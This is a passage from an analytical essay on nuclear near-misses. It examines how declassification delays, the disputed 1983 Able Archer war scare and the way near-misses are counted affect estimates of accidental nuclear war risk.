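Archives do not file near-misses as a separate category. Sagan spent several years on *The Limits of Safety* (1993), searching formerly classified archives, filing freedom-of-information requests and interviewing people who had been involved. The book tests two theories about organisations that handle dangerous technology. According to the first, good design and discipline can almost eliminate serious accidents. According to the second, normal accident theory, complicated systems eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw.

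Sagan expected nuclear weapons to be a hard test for normal accident theory, because everyone involved had very strong reasons to avoid an accident. He still found a series of close calls, many of them during the Cuban missile crisis. A commenter on Wildeford's post recalls that Sagan was probably the first researcher to identify two of the ten incidents on Wildeford's list. If so, those two entries depended on research that one scholar did roughly three decades after the events.

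Sagan thought his cases were only the tip of the iceberg. The commenter attributes this view mainly to the difficulty of the search, and adds a reason from normal accident theory. If complex systems fail in unexpected ways, a reader may not realise that a dull entry about a faulty circuit or a misplaced tape describes a step towards war. Declassifying a document therefore does not guarantee that anyone will count the incident in it. However, the incidents hardest to recognise may also be the least dangerous, and a false alarm that woke a president would be difficult to miss.

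### Russia and China

The 25-year rule covers only American records, and researchers have much less access elsewhere. Jones complains at length about American secrecy over Able Archer, but he still considers that "extremely limited access" better than what Russia offers. Many of the relevant Soviet documents describe methods of gathering intelligence or controlling nuclear weapons that Russia may still use, so the government has a reason to keep even old ones secret.

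Much of what historians know about the Soviet side came from other sources. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, described the alarm in Moscow. American signals intelligence picked up the Soviet alert, and the end of communist rule opened files in other Warsaw Pact countries. Retired Soviet officers gave interviews, some of which contradict the idea of a serious war scare. The Chatham House list of close calls also relies on testimonies and interviews as well as declassified documents. Such testimony is running out because most of the important figures from 1983 are now dead.

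China has had no comparable upheaval to expose its files, which may help explain its empty record. Forecasters can assume that some Russian incidents will emerge after a long delay. They have no Chinese delay to measure, and waiting another decade may not make China's record more informative.

### Fifteen missing pages

The State Department publishes an official collection of documents on American foreign policy, *Foreign Relations of the United States*. A 1991 law requires it to be thorough, accurate and reliable, and to appear within 30 years of the events. In February 2021, more than 37 years after the Able Archer exercise, the department published a volume on relations with the Soviet Union from 1983 to 1985, following a four-year declassification review. The volume contained the text of the Perroots memo, as the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"*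 (2021) announced.

The National Security Archive then asked the CIA for a copy of the original memo. The CIA released only the cover letter, arguing that the rest could reveal intelligence methods that were still useful. In October 2022 a federal judge, James Boasberg, sided with the CIA. He ruled, for reasons he could not make public, that the agency had not been properly involved in publishing the memo. The Washington Post's *An Official U.S. History Revealed a Cold War Nuclear Scare* (2022) reported later that month that the State Department had taken the whole volume offline.

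An appeals court upheld Boasberg's decision on 7 June 2024. According to the Justice Department's summary of *National Security Archive v. CIA* (2024), the court reasoned that the State Department had published the text but the CIA had not, so the CIA had never officially acknowledged it and could still refuse to release its copy. The judges also held that further disclosure might harm national security even after publication.

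When the volume reappeared in January 2025, it was 15 pages shorter. The Perroots memo was gone, along with a reply in which two senior CIA staff had accepted part of his criticism. A short note marked the gap without explaining it. Jones, by then a journalist at the *Washington Post*, noticed the change and reported it that November. In *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*, he quotes the department's explanation that it "was not required to provide public notice". The department cited the court decisions as its reason for the deletion, although the appeals court had not told it to remove anything.

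The deletion seems to be unique, since a colleague of Jones's compared every volume on the department's website with an older copy and found no others. The National Security Archive and the Internet Archive both have the missing pages, so the incident is still public and d is still 1 for Able Archer.

Other events of 2025 may do more to delay the disclosure of later incidents. In April the Trump administration dismissed all nine members of the committee of historians that oversees the series, and the committee cancelled its remaining meetings for the year. New members need security clearances, which generally take a year or longer. The series was already missing its 30-year deadline. The committee's former chairman said most of the current work was on volumes about the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations, which ended in January 1993. The official history had therefore barely approached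 the period for which Wildeford's list has no entries.

### What delay does to a trend

Wildeford's ten incidents all happened between 1945 and 1995, a rate of 0.2 a year. At that rate, we would expect 5.4 more in the 27 years to 2022, and the chance of none is exp(−5.4), or about 0.5%. Taken at face value, the absence of incidents after 1995 is strong evidence that the rate fell.

The calculation assumes that the public hears about every incident immediately. Suppose instead that the reporting delay varies at random around a mean of m years, following an exponential distribution. In this distribution, a secret incident has the same chance of coming out in any given year, however long it has already been secret. An incident that happened *a* years ago is then public with probability 1 − exp(−a/m). Averaging over a period of T years up to the present gives the share of its incidents that are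 public by now:

d = 1 − (m/T) × (1 − exp(−T/m))

With m = 25 and T = 27, d is about 0.39. The expected number of *known* incidents falls from 5.4 to 2.1, so even without a real decline, the chance of an empty record rises from exp(−5.4), or about 0.5%, to exp(−2.1), or about 12%.

These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured the mean delay. The known delays are a poor sample, since they come only from incidents that have already been revealed. They include the 40 years it took to learn about the nuclear-armed Soviet submarine, but not the delay for any incident from 1962 that is still secret. The figures also depend on how the delays are distributed, as the following variations show.

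| Assumed delay | Share of 1995–2022 incidents public by 2022 | Chance of an empty record at 0.2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.5% |
| None for half of incidents, exponential with a mean of 25 years for the rest | 69% | 2% |
| Exponential, mean of 10 years | 65% | 3% |
| Exponential, mean of 25 years | 39% | 12% |
| Exponential, mean of 40 years | 27% | 23% |
| Exactly 25 years for every incident | 7% | 67% |

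If every incident stayed secret for exactly 25 years, the quiet period would be almost worthless as evidence, because only incidents from before 1997 could have come out by 2022. The opposite assumption, that many incidents become public immediately, has some support. The public learned within weeks about the nuclear missiles that a bomber crew mistakenly flew across the United States in 2007, and about the missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022. But both incidents were harder to hide than a false alarm inside a command centre, because the 2007 missiles passed through two air bases and the Indian missile landed in another country.

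The pace of 0.2 incidents a year counts only known incidents. If delays in disclosure are exponentially distributed and average 25 years, only about 85% of the incidents from 1945 to 1995 would have been public by 2022, so the true pace would have been about 0.23 a year. The chance of an empty record after 1995 would then be 9% instead of 12%, which slightly strengthens the evidence for a real decline.

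Declassification delays have a large effect on Wildeford's forecast. The forecast gives a 28% chance of another incident within a decade, which is about what 27 fully visible quiet years would imply. If only 39% of incidents are public, those 27 years provide only as much evidence as 10.5 fully visible ones, and the chance rises to 10/(10 + 10.5), or 49%. With Wildeford's 5% chance of escalation, the risk of an accidental nuclear exchange within the decade rises from about 2% to about 4.5%.

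There are also good reasons to think the rate really fell. Computer errors dominate Wildeford's list, and better sensors should make them rarer. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from more than 63,000 weapons in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000. Policy has removed some dangers altogether. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports that the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air the day after one crashed in Greenland in 1968.

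These reasons do not all apply equally to Wildeford's list. Smaller arsenals and grounded bombers mean fewer weapons accidents, but a harmless object can look like a missile on radar however many warheads there are. Better sensors are more relevant, but one commenter on Wildeford's post argues that warning systems have also grown into larger networks with more parts that can fail, so the net improvement is hard to judge.

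The older part of the record is more convincing evidence of a decline. Wildeford finds that incidents were most frequent in the 1960s and had become much rarer before the quiet period began. Disclosure delays can explain little of that earlier fall. With a mean delay of 25 years, about 90% of incidents from 1965 would have been public by 2022, compared with 77% of those from 1985. A forecaster therefore has reason to believe that accidental incidents became less common during the Cold War, but much weaker evidence that they have almost stopped since.

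## How close were the known nuclear close calls?

Secrecy can make a danger seem greater as well as hide it. A defector or retired officer can tell a frightening story while the records that would test it stay closed, and other writers repeat it until it seems well established. Some of the most famous Cold War anecdotes are probably false. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, doubts that Nikita Khrushchev ever banged his shoe on the table at the United Nations. If some near-miss stories are similarly unreliable, a list of close calls can include events that were never dangerous and omit dangerous ones that are still secret.

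### Luck or control?

Researchers disagree about how to read even the well-documented cases. Lewis and colleagues, who compiled the Chatham House list, think the world has been lucky. Governments usually credit deterrence for the absence of nuclear war since 1945, but on several occasions an individual prevented disaster by using their own judgement, often against protocol or political guidance. Officers depend on warning systems that can fail, and leaders may have too little time to check. Human judgement has favoured caution so far, but it may not next time. Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the report, has argued in later work that people are overconfident about how well governments can manage a nuclear crisis. *What Luck Has to Do With It* (Kalanyos, 2025) names several people who managed such crises and acknowledged the role of luck, including the last commander of America's Strategic Air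 Command and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, who had long argued the opposite.

In *"On the brink"—really?*, the French strategic analyst Bruno Tertrais (2017) examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and rated them from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He thinks many supposed close calls were cases in which a safeguard worked. The false alarm of June 1980, for example, never reached the conference at which the president would have decided whether to launch. With rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons were careful. On this view, careful officers are part of the system, so their caution should not be counted as luck.

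Historians have argued over Able Archer 83, the NATO exercise of November 1983, in enough detail to test both views.

### The Soviet alert

NATO held Able Archer every year, but the 1983 version was unusual. According to a British intelligence report from March 1984, which the National Security Archive has posted, NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for the move to nuclear war. The imaginary forces moved from normal readiness to full alert, as real forces would before a war, instead of starting at full alert as they had in earlier years. The exercise also came two months after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and shortly before new American missiles were due to arrive in Europe.

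The most detailed account of the Soviet reaction is a memo by Leonard Perroots, reproduced in pages of the State Department's *Editorial Note* that the department later deleted. On the evening of 2 November, which Perroots dates as the night before the exercise began, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. They had orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it at thirty minutes' readiness. If the order applied to the whole force, at least 108 aircraft were involved. One squadron asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight problem, and Perroots's analysts inferred that the crews were loading wartime weapons for the first time. Soviet units also stopped flying, but Western intelligence took about a week to notice because a weekend and a public holiday seemed to explain the lack of flights.

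Perroots advised his commander not to raise the American alert level. On 2 December, three weeks after the exercise ended, the National Security Agency reported that the Soviet 4th Air Army had also gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known this at the time.

The American intelligence reports are good evidence of what Soviet air units did, because they were written at the time rather than from later recollection. They don't show why the units did it. An air force might arm its aircraft because it expects an attack or because it wants to show an opponent that it is ready. Two CIA officials who replied to Perroots agreed that the alert was abnormal and worrisome, but pointed out that no other Soviet strategic forces had adopted such a posture and that the air units had stood down within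 days.

Journalists were less cautious than the State Department historians who published the memo in February 2021. Jones and Hoffman (2021), in *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets*, reported that the records confirmed a "war scare". Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) reported that top Soviet leaders had believed the war game was real. The historians wrote that the Soviet military had "unquestionably" reacted differently than to earlier exercises, but that its reasons were still unclear. The alert could have reflected the tensions of the time, a propaganda campaign or a real belief that the United States was about to strike.

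### What the advisory board could know

Two American intelligence estimates in 1984 stated confidently that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" with the United States. The president's intelligence advisory board, which investigated after Perroots's memo, judged the estimates overconfident. Its 1990 report concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". When the report became public, the National Security Archive (2015) announced that the document showed the war scare had been real.

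The board was more hesitant about the exercise itself. It wrote that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" about a real attack, and that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge. It interviewed only American and British officials, and it finished before historians could use the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries. The report is strong evidence that American analysts were overconfident in 1984, because they had dismissed the alert as a counter-exercise while admitting that it was larger than usual. It is much weaker evidence of what anyone in Moscow believed.

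### One witness, many books

The claim that Moscow feared an attack during Able Archer comes mainly from Oleg Gordievsky, Britain's spy in the KGB's London office. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles traces the story through four books published between 1988 and 1995 and finds that all four are essentially versions of Gordievsky's recollections. Later authors cited those books and then one another. A count of publications would show dozens of sources for the war scare, but most of them depend on Gordievsky.

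Gordievsky's most important claim is that KGB headquarters sent an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November (he could not remember which) reporting an alert at American bases and suggesting that preparations for a first strike might have begun. Nobody has found the telegram in an archive, and KGB officers who were then at the Washington embassy do not remember it. Even if it turns up, it might not prove much. Gordievsky said that KGB posts had to report alarming information whether or not they believed it, so rumours could easily travel through official channels.

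Gordievsky also described RYaN, a KGB project to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. Its indicators included crowded government car parks, blood drives and the evacuation of museum collections. Miles argues from East German files that RYaN could not have caused a panic in 1983, because it was still a research project. The KGB and its allies did not settle the list of 292 indicators until 1986. A month before Able Archer, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the central decisions had yet to be made.

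That argument is incomplete because, although RYaN's computer system was unfinished, KGB officers could still send in reports by hand, and headquarters had given some foreign posts preliminary instructions in February 1983. According to Perroots's memo, Gordievsky thought the London office's reports that summer might have added to the alarm in Moscow. He also said he had never believed in the threat and that the whole campaign might have been an internal political ploy.

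Perroots stressed that Gordievsky knew nothing about the military alert. That makes Gordievsky a poor witness to the crisis, but it also means the evidence for the alert does not depend on him. No available document connects the fear he described to the behaviour shown in the intercepted orders.

### Silence and denials in Moscow

If Soviet leaders had expected a nuclear attack, they would probably have met to discuss it. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, held an emergency meeting the day after Soviet forces shot down the Korean airliner. At its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic business. At the next, on 24 November, it touched on national security and decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed across the border. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, later said that the exercise never came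 up.

Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was seriously ill at the time, so some historians suggest that the important conversations took place at his bedside and left no record. Miles replies that Andropov's security detail recalled no emergency visits and that many of the officials who would have been there have since denied there was a scare.

Those denials come from people in very different jobs. The ambassador in Washington, the first deputy foreign minister, a former chief of staff of the missile forces and the General Staff's chief adviser on nuclear doctrine all said either that nobody expected an attack or that the exercise never reached them. Their agreement is impressive, but they were speaking years later, and military men may be reluctant to admit fear or misjudgement. An official who had worried about NATO's manoeuvres that autumn could also honestly deny having worried about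 Able Archer if he did not know the exercise by that name. Sergei Akhromeev, then first deputy chief of the General Staff, could not remember Able Archer at all, but thought that the larger manoeuvres leading up to it had been the most dangerous of NATO's exercises.

Files from Moscow's allies support the denials. East German officers knew the script of the exercise in advance, and wrote that its escalation to nuclear war did not reflect NATO's actual view of the world. The Czechoslovak military covered it in little more than a page of its report. But neither country controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive has posted a confidential Soviet General Staff article from February 1984 whose author complained that NATO's 1983 exercises had been hard to distinguish from preparations for large-scale aggression. The article was not meant for Western readers, but it opens with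 a quotation from the defence minister and may simply repeat the official line.

Miles also argues from the timing of the Warsaw Pact alert, which he says ended on 9 November, the day NATO's scenario moved to nuclear weapons. Commanders who feared a disguised attack would hardly have relaxed then. But elsewhere in the same article he dates the simulated nuclear use to 7–11 November, which would mean the alert overlapped with it for two days. The title of the American report on the 4th Air Army gives the dates 2–11 November, which could refer to either the alert or the exercise.

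Miles wrote that article before Perroots's memo was released, but a month after the release, Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, again called the scare a myth. He is probably right about the Soviet leadership, since the records and interviews are hard to reconcile with a Politburo that was considering a first strike. But the air units' alert was real, and a situation can be dangerous even if nobody at the top wants a war. According to Gordievsky, analysts in Moscow had predicted that the West would attack from the alert level that NATO was simulating when Perroots gave his advice. If Perroots had recommended arming American aircraft for real, Soviet commanders would have seen much of what those analysts had told them to expect. The Politburo's silence is little help in judging what those commanders would have done next.

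### How Cuba came to look more dangerous

New evidence changed the history of the Cuban missile crisis in the opposite direction. Many analysts used to believe that Kennedy and Khrushchev had kept firm control of events. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the risk of war at one in 100, and Douglas Dillon, another adviser, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Kennedy thought the odds of war might be as high as one in two. In *The Danger of False Peril*, Stigler (2016) concedes that the president may have been too pessimistic, but finds it sobering that a leader would choose to begin a crisis while believing the odds were that high.

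Hellman points out that the Americans who wanted to invade Cuba did not know that Soviet forces there had battlefield nuclear weapons they could have used against the landing. The Americans also did not know that the submarines their destroyers were harassing carried nuclear torpedoes. Bundy's estimate of one in 100 did not account for either danger.

The presence of these weapons is better established than the most dramatic story about them, that a Soviet captain ordered his torpedo armed. That story depends on crew members' memories, and Hellman describes it as an allegation. A forecaster who discounts Gordievsky's uncorroborated telegram should be cautious about this story too, though the torpedo was a danger whether or not anyone gave the order.

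Cuba also shows the limits of leaders' records. The records of Kennedy's meetings during the crisis don't mention nuclear torpedoes, because nobody in the room knew about them. Politburo minutes from 1983 could have the same gap, so although they are good evidence of what the leaders discussed, they are poor evidence of what might have gone wrong at an airfield in Poland.

Opening the archives can make a close call look more or less dangerous, so forecasters cannot apply one standard correction to every case. Soviet sources revealed additional dangers in the Cuban missile crisis, while Eastern European files made a deliberate Soviet first strike in 1983 look less likely.

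### What each side means by luck

Part of the dispute is over what "luck" means. Kalanyos, drawing on Pelopidas, uses "nuclear luck" for cases in which something slipped past the people managing the risk and factors outside their plans then stopped it from escalating. Luck in this sense differs from risk because nobody can calculate it. Pelopidas has criticised the strategist Thomas Schelling for treating accidental war as a matter of probabilities, and so underrating what nobody can predict or control. Lewis and colleagues use the word more loosely, for outcomes that depended on an individual's judgement and that official procedures did not guarantee. Writers who emphasise control reserve it for outcomes that careful people did not bring about.

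The same facts can be read as evidence of luck or of control. On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, a Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, immediately dismissed the alarm as false, and the General Staff in Moscow accepted his judgment at once. Lewis and colleagues count the incident as a case of near nuclear use. Miles treats it as evidence of calm, arguing that officers who really expected an American attack would have challenged Petrov. The two sides could settle much of this disagreement by finding out whether another officer would have made the same decision. The system was fairly safe that night if nine out of ten officers would have done so, but not if Petrov was unusual.

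Perroots's decision was lucky in a different way. He chose restraint partly because the most alarming intelligence had not reached him, so a better warning system might have made the situation more dangerous. The advisory board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", and according to the CIA officials, Perroots believed he had made the right judgement for the wrong reasons. He broke no rule, so Able Archer doesn't support the claim that disobedience saved the world.

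Because Kalanyos's kind of luck can't be calculated, the practical response is to use a wide range for the escalation probability p. Leaving the unknown factors out would amount to assuming they are harmless.

### The documents that would help

Several closed files could narrow the disagreement about Able Archer:

- the original orders to the Soviet air units, which might give the reason for the alert and the steps the crews took with nuclear weapons
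- Soviet military and KGB assessments from November 1983, including Gordievsky's telegram if it exists
- the blacked-out passages of the advisory board's report, and the interviews behind it
- a British intelligence report from 1984 on how to detect Soviet preparations for war

Both sides have claimed support from what they expect the secret files to contain, but outsiders cannot check these claims. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) argued that the danger might prove even greater once the remaining American and British secrets came out. Gordon Barrass, a former member of the British committee that produced the main classified assessment, says this assessment is more reassuring than the American one.

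Some of the evidence may be lost. The advisory board described a report based on KGB documents that Gordievsky had supplied, but the CIA has told the National Security Archive that it cannot find such a report. In a more recently released study, the CIA admits that it does not know how far the war scare reflected a real fear of imminent war and how far Soviet officials created or used it for their own ends.

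Even complete archives could show what Soviet commanders believed, but not what they would have done if Perroots had given different advice. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* makes a similar point about the whole period since 1945. Explaining why a war did not happen is harder than explaining why one did, and historians still disagree about the causes of the First World War after studying millions of pages on it.

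### Counting doubtful cases

Anyone compiling a list of close calls has to include or exclude each case, but the evidence about Able Archer does not justify either choice. The advisory board's main complaint about the 1984 estimates was similar. It thought analysts should have set out several possible explanations and compared the risks of each, instead of defending one.

Forecasters can give each doubtful case a weight equal to the probability that it was a true near-miss, and give each clear case a weight of 1. The expected number of near-misses on a list is the sum of the weights. For example, three clear cases and four doubtful ones weighted 0.25 each add up to four near-misses, compared with three if only the clear cases are counted and seven if all of them are.

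The weight depends on the forecaster's exact question. Suppose the question about Able Archer is whether Soviet leaders feared an imminent attack, and the forecaster starts at 50%. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the Politburo records would be silent 95% of the time if the leaders had no such fear and 30% of the time if they did. The forecaster should then lower the probability to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.95), or 24%, because the records are silent. But an event can be a near-miss even if the leaders were not afraid. If the question is whether the air units' alert could have escalated had NATO responded in kind, the Politburo would probably have been silent either way, and the weight should hardly change. Much of the disagreement between Miles and his opponents comes from treating these two questions as one.

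Weights also affect the choice of p. Wildeford's 5% is the chance that any given incident on his list would escalate. If that figure already allows for the possibility that some incidents were harmless, reducing the count as well would discount for the same doubt twice. Suppose only five of ten listed incidents were true near-misses. An average p of 5% across all ten gives the same total risk as 10% for the five real ones and zero for the rest. A forecaster who uses a weighted count therefore needs a value of p for true near-misses only.

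Doubts about different cases are also connected, because they often depend on how well safeguards work in general. If ten cases each have a weight of 0.5, the expected number of true near-misses is five. If the doubts were independent, there would be an 89% chance that the true number was between three and seven. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that Pelopidas is broadly right and 80% of such cases were real, and a 50% chance that Tertrais is broadly right and only 20% were. The expected number is still five, but the most likely numbers are now around eight and two. Over 77 years, those would give rates of about 0.10 and 0.03 a year. A forecaster should calculate the risk separately for each rate, with a matching value of p, and average only the final probabilities.

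## If many near-misses are hidden, was the danger greater or smaller?

Suppose historians found ninety more close calls as serious as the ten on Wildeford's list. One natural reaction is to conclude that nuclear war was likelier than anyone thought, because the world risked it a hundred times instead of ten. The essay *less hollywood more car crash*, from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, reasons along these lines and calls nuclear near-misses "a systemic feature" of the weapons rather than a string of unconnected accidents.

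Another natural reaction is to feel relieved and conclude that the typical incident was less dangerous than it seemed when historians knew of only ten, since all hundred ended without a war.

Learning of hidden near-misses can reasonably make the danger seem greater or smaller. The extra incidents raise λ, the rate of near-misses, but because they ended peacefully, they also lower p, the chance that a near-miss becomes a catastrophe. The risk depends on the product of λ and p. How much the fall in p offsets the rise in λ depends on how the forecaster estimated p.

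### Estimating p from the same record

Wildeford's 5% comes from the ten incidents themselves. A commenter on Wildeford's post quotes the calculation, which uses the rule of succession, a formula for estimating a probability from a short run of trials. Ten incidents and no wars would naively give a p of zero, which nobody believes. The rule avoids this by adding imaginary trials to the real ones, to represent what the forecaster believed beforehand. Wildeford started from a chance of roughly 10%, which the calculation treats as eleven imaginary incidents, one of which led to war. With the ten real incidents, that makes one war in 21:

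p = 1/(11 + 10) = 1/21, or about 4.8%

If there were really n incidents, p is 1/(11 + n). Spread over the 77 years to 2022, they happened at a rate of n/77 a year, so the yearly risk is

λp = n / (77 × (11 + n))

With 10 incidents, this is 0.62% a year. With 100 it is 1.17%, and with 1,000 it is 1.28%. A hundredfold undercount therefore only about doubles the estimate. (All three figures average over the whole 77 years, so they are higher than Wildeford's forecast, which gives more weight to the quiet period since 1995.)

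The estimate never passes 1/77, or 1.30%, however large n gets. The real incidents almost cancel out of the formula, leaving one imaginary war divided by 77 years. A forecaster who ignored near-misses and started with no opinion about how often accidental nuclear wars happen would also get 1/77 from 77 years without one. Past a certain point, hearing about more survived incidents adds no information beyond the fact that no such war happened.

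The cancellation is much weaker for a forecaster who started out more optimistic. The same commenter thought a 10% prior "smells a bit high". Starting from 1 in 100 means adding a hundred imaginary incidents, so ten real ones barely change the estimate. The hundredfold undercount then makes a tenfold difference, as the middle column shows.

| Incidents in 77 years | λp a year, starting from 1 in 11 | λp a year, starting from 1 in 100 | λp a year, p fixed at 5% |
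|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62% | 0.12% | 0.65% |
| 100 | 1.17% | 0.65% | 6.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.28% | 1.18% | 65% |

### Getting p from somewhere else

The last column is for a forecaster who didn't get the 5% by counting incidents that ended peacefully. An engineer might calculate p from the failure rates of safeguards, or a historian might judge it from the details of a few incidents. If the hidden incidents don't change that figure, ten times as many incidents means ten times the risk.

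It is hard to leave the figure alone for long, though. At 5% each, the world had a 60% chance of getting through ten incidents without a war, but only a 0.6% chance of getting through a hundred. A thousand incidents would have led to about fifty wars. A forecaster who learns of ninety more incidents must either believe in an extraordinary run of luck or lower p. (Some philosophers object that only survivors can do this sum, which a later section takes up.)

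The right reduction depends on how good the evidence for 5% was. If it was equivalent to watching twenty incidents, one of which led to war, then a hundred more peaceful ones lower p to 1/120, or 0.8%. If it was equivalent to watching a thousand incidents and fifty wars, p falls only to 4.5%. Keeping p at 5% is reasonable only with evidence of the stronger kind, and nobody has published any for nuclear war. Rowan, in *A Perfect Record*, warns that American assessments of nuclear weapons risk are subjective, may neglect human error and are mostly not public. Baum and colleagues compiled 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but did not estimate a probability from them because experts disagree about how close each one came. In some accounts they cite, for example, the Soviet submarine of 1962 never came close to firing its nuclear torpedo.

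Civil nuclear power has much better evidence. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a programme that assigns a separate p to each serious reactor incident. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes the method. Analysts place the incident on an event tree, a diagram of the safety systems that would have had to fail next, and calculate the chance that enough of them would have failed to damage the core. They also allow for operators fixing the problem in time.

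Engineers still disputed the results. According to an NRC document, the industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, complained that the first study's event trees did not adequately reflect real equipment. It also thought the analysts gave operators too little credit for improvising and counted some irrelevant failures.

Lewis (1984), in *Precursors in Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability*, started from an engineering estimate of the risk of a reactor core melt, then updated it using the number of near-misses so far and the absence of a melt. Under reasonable assumptions, the estimated probability of a melt fell by a factor of two to four, because the absence of a melt lowered the estimate more than the near-misses raised it.

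### Old incidents and recent ones

A forecast of the next decade depends on when the hidden incidents happened. Recent incidents are the best guide to the future λ, but a forecaster can use incidents of any age to estimate p.

Suppose a forecaster estimates λ only from the 27 years since 1995, starting with no opinion about the rate, and estimates p by the rule of succession. With Wildeford's ten incidents, the chance of an accidental exchange within a decade is about 1.7%. If an archive then revealed ten more incidents from the 1960s, λ would stay the same, p would fall to 1/31, and the forecast would drop to 1.2%. A single newly revealed incident from 2010 would instead raise the forecast to 3.3%, because it would double the estimated rate. This assumes that incidents in the 1960s were about as likely to escalate as incidents are now, which is debatable, but it means that new revelations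 about the Cold War need not raise the forecast.

Allowing for declassification delays raised Wildeford's forecast from about 2% to 4.5%, with p kept at 5%. This allowance implies roughly three hidden incidents, all of which the world survived. Including them in the estimate of p as well lowers the forecast to about 4%, so most of the increase remains.

### Hidden incidents may be milder or worse

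All of these calculations assume that the hidden incidents are as likely to escalate as the known ones. If they are not, their number can be very misleading, because the total risk is the sum of each incident's chance of escalating.

Sattison's figures for reactors give some idea of how uneven those chances can be. From 1984 to 1986 the NRC programme identified 145 "precursors", incidents that could have led to core damage. The chance of damage ranged from less than one in a billion to more than one in a hundred. Sattison gives only the range in which each incident fell, but if we take the logarithmic midpoint of each range, the five worst incidents account for about four fifths of the total risk. The 112 mildest, about three quarters of the incidents, account for about 2%. Not knowing about those 112 would therefore barely change an estimate of the total risk, but missing the worst incident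 would reduce it by more than half.

The number of recorded near-misses can rise while the danger falls. Using the same selection criteria, the programme found 169 precursors in 1969–1979, about 15 a year, and 58 in 1980–1981, or 29 a year. More reactors were running by then, but the estimated rate of severe core damage fell from 2.3 to 0.16 per thousand reactor-years. Sattison attributes the fall to more reliable systems, extra protective features and fewer linked failures.

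There are reasons to expect hidden nuclear weapons incidents of both kinds. Many are probably minor, like most of the entries on the Defense Atomic Support Agency's list. If the ninety extra incidents are trivial, it is a mistake to put them into the formula with Wildeford's ten, because the formula would raise the yearly risk from 0.62% to 1.17% even though the new incidents added almost no danger. Surviving ninety trivial incidents is also weak evidence about the ten serious ones. The forecaster should estimate λ and p separately for each group and add the resulting risks.

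Hidden near-misses could mean the danger was greater, because governments have most reason to hide their worst mistakes. Suppose the ten known incidents each had a 5% chance of ending in war, and one hidden incident had a 25% chance. Including the hidden incident raises the expected number of wars from 0.5 to 0.75, so the public list would cover ten of the eleven incidents but account for only two thirds of the expected wars.

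### Turchin's hundred to one

Alexei Turchin, who writes about risks to human survival, makes up for the lack of evidence on how likely a nuclear near-miss is to lead to war by using a rate from industry. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* applies a rule of thumb from other fields, which is that about 100 near-misses occur for every accident. The Cold War produced several dozen known near-misses, and Turchin guesses in a reply to a comment that the public knows of only one in ten. That implies several hundred near-misses, which at one war per hundred should have produced several nuclear wars. Turchin's summary therefore concludes that war was very probable and that we live in an improbable world where it didn't happen.

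The main text draws a more cautious conclusion. It cites other industrial ratios of 300, 600 and 3,000 to one, and says that if the ratio is in the hundreds, the absence of nuclear war does not show that we survived through this kind of luck.

The arithmetic can support either conclusion. Suppose 50 near-misses are known and the true total is ten times that, or 500. If one near-miss in 100 leads to war, as Turchin prefers to assume, the expected number of wars is five and the chance of having had none is 0.7%. If one in 3,000 does, the chance of having had none is 85%. Wildeford's stricter list has ten known near-misses, which would make the total 100, and even Turchin's ratio then gives a 37% chance of no war. One commenter on the essay tried different ratios and incident rates and got a risk of nuclear winter from 0.21% to 63% per century.

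The absence of war is also evidence about the ratio of near-misses to wars. If ratios of 100 to one and 3,000 to one seemed equally plausible at first, 500 near-misses without a war would make the second more than 100 times as likely as the first. Unless the objection about survivors is right, the borrowed ratio is probably wrong for nuclear weapons.

### Where the industrial ratios come from

Turchin's figure comes from a paper on near-miss reporting, which gives 50 to 100 near-misses per accident "in several industries". The most famous such ratio dates from 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, a pioneer of workplace safety, estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle.

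Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, looked for the research behind the triangle and could not find it. Neither could someone who co-wrote a later edition of Heinrich's book. The description of the 330 accidents also changed between editions without explanation. In the first edition, they all had the same cause. By the third, they were "of the same kind and involving the same person". The claim that the figures came from over 5,000 cases first appeared in the fourth edition, 28 years after the first. Manuele doubts that such a database existed, because it would have needed more than 4,500 files on accidents in which nobody was hurt, and hardly anyone kept such files in the 1920s.

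Heinrich's "major injury" was also much milder than it sounds. It meant any case an employer reported to an insurer or the state compensation commissioner, and most of these were not even fractures. A ratio of 300 near-misses to one reported case does not show how many near-misses occur per death, let alone per catastrophe.

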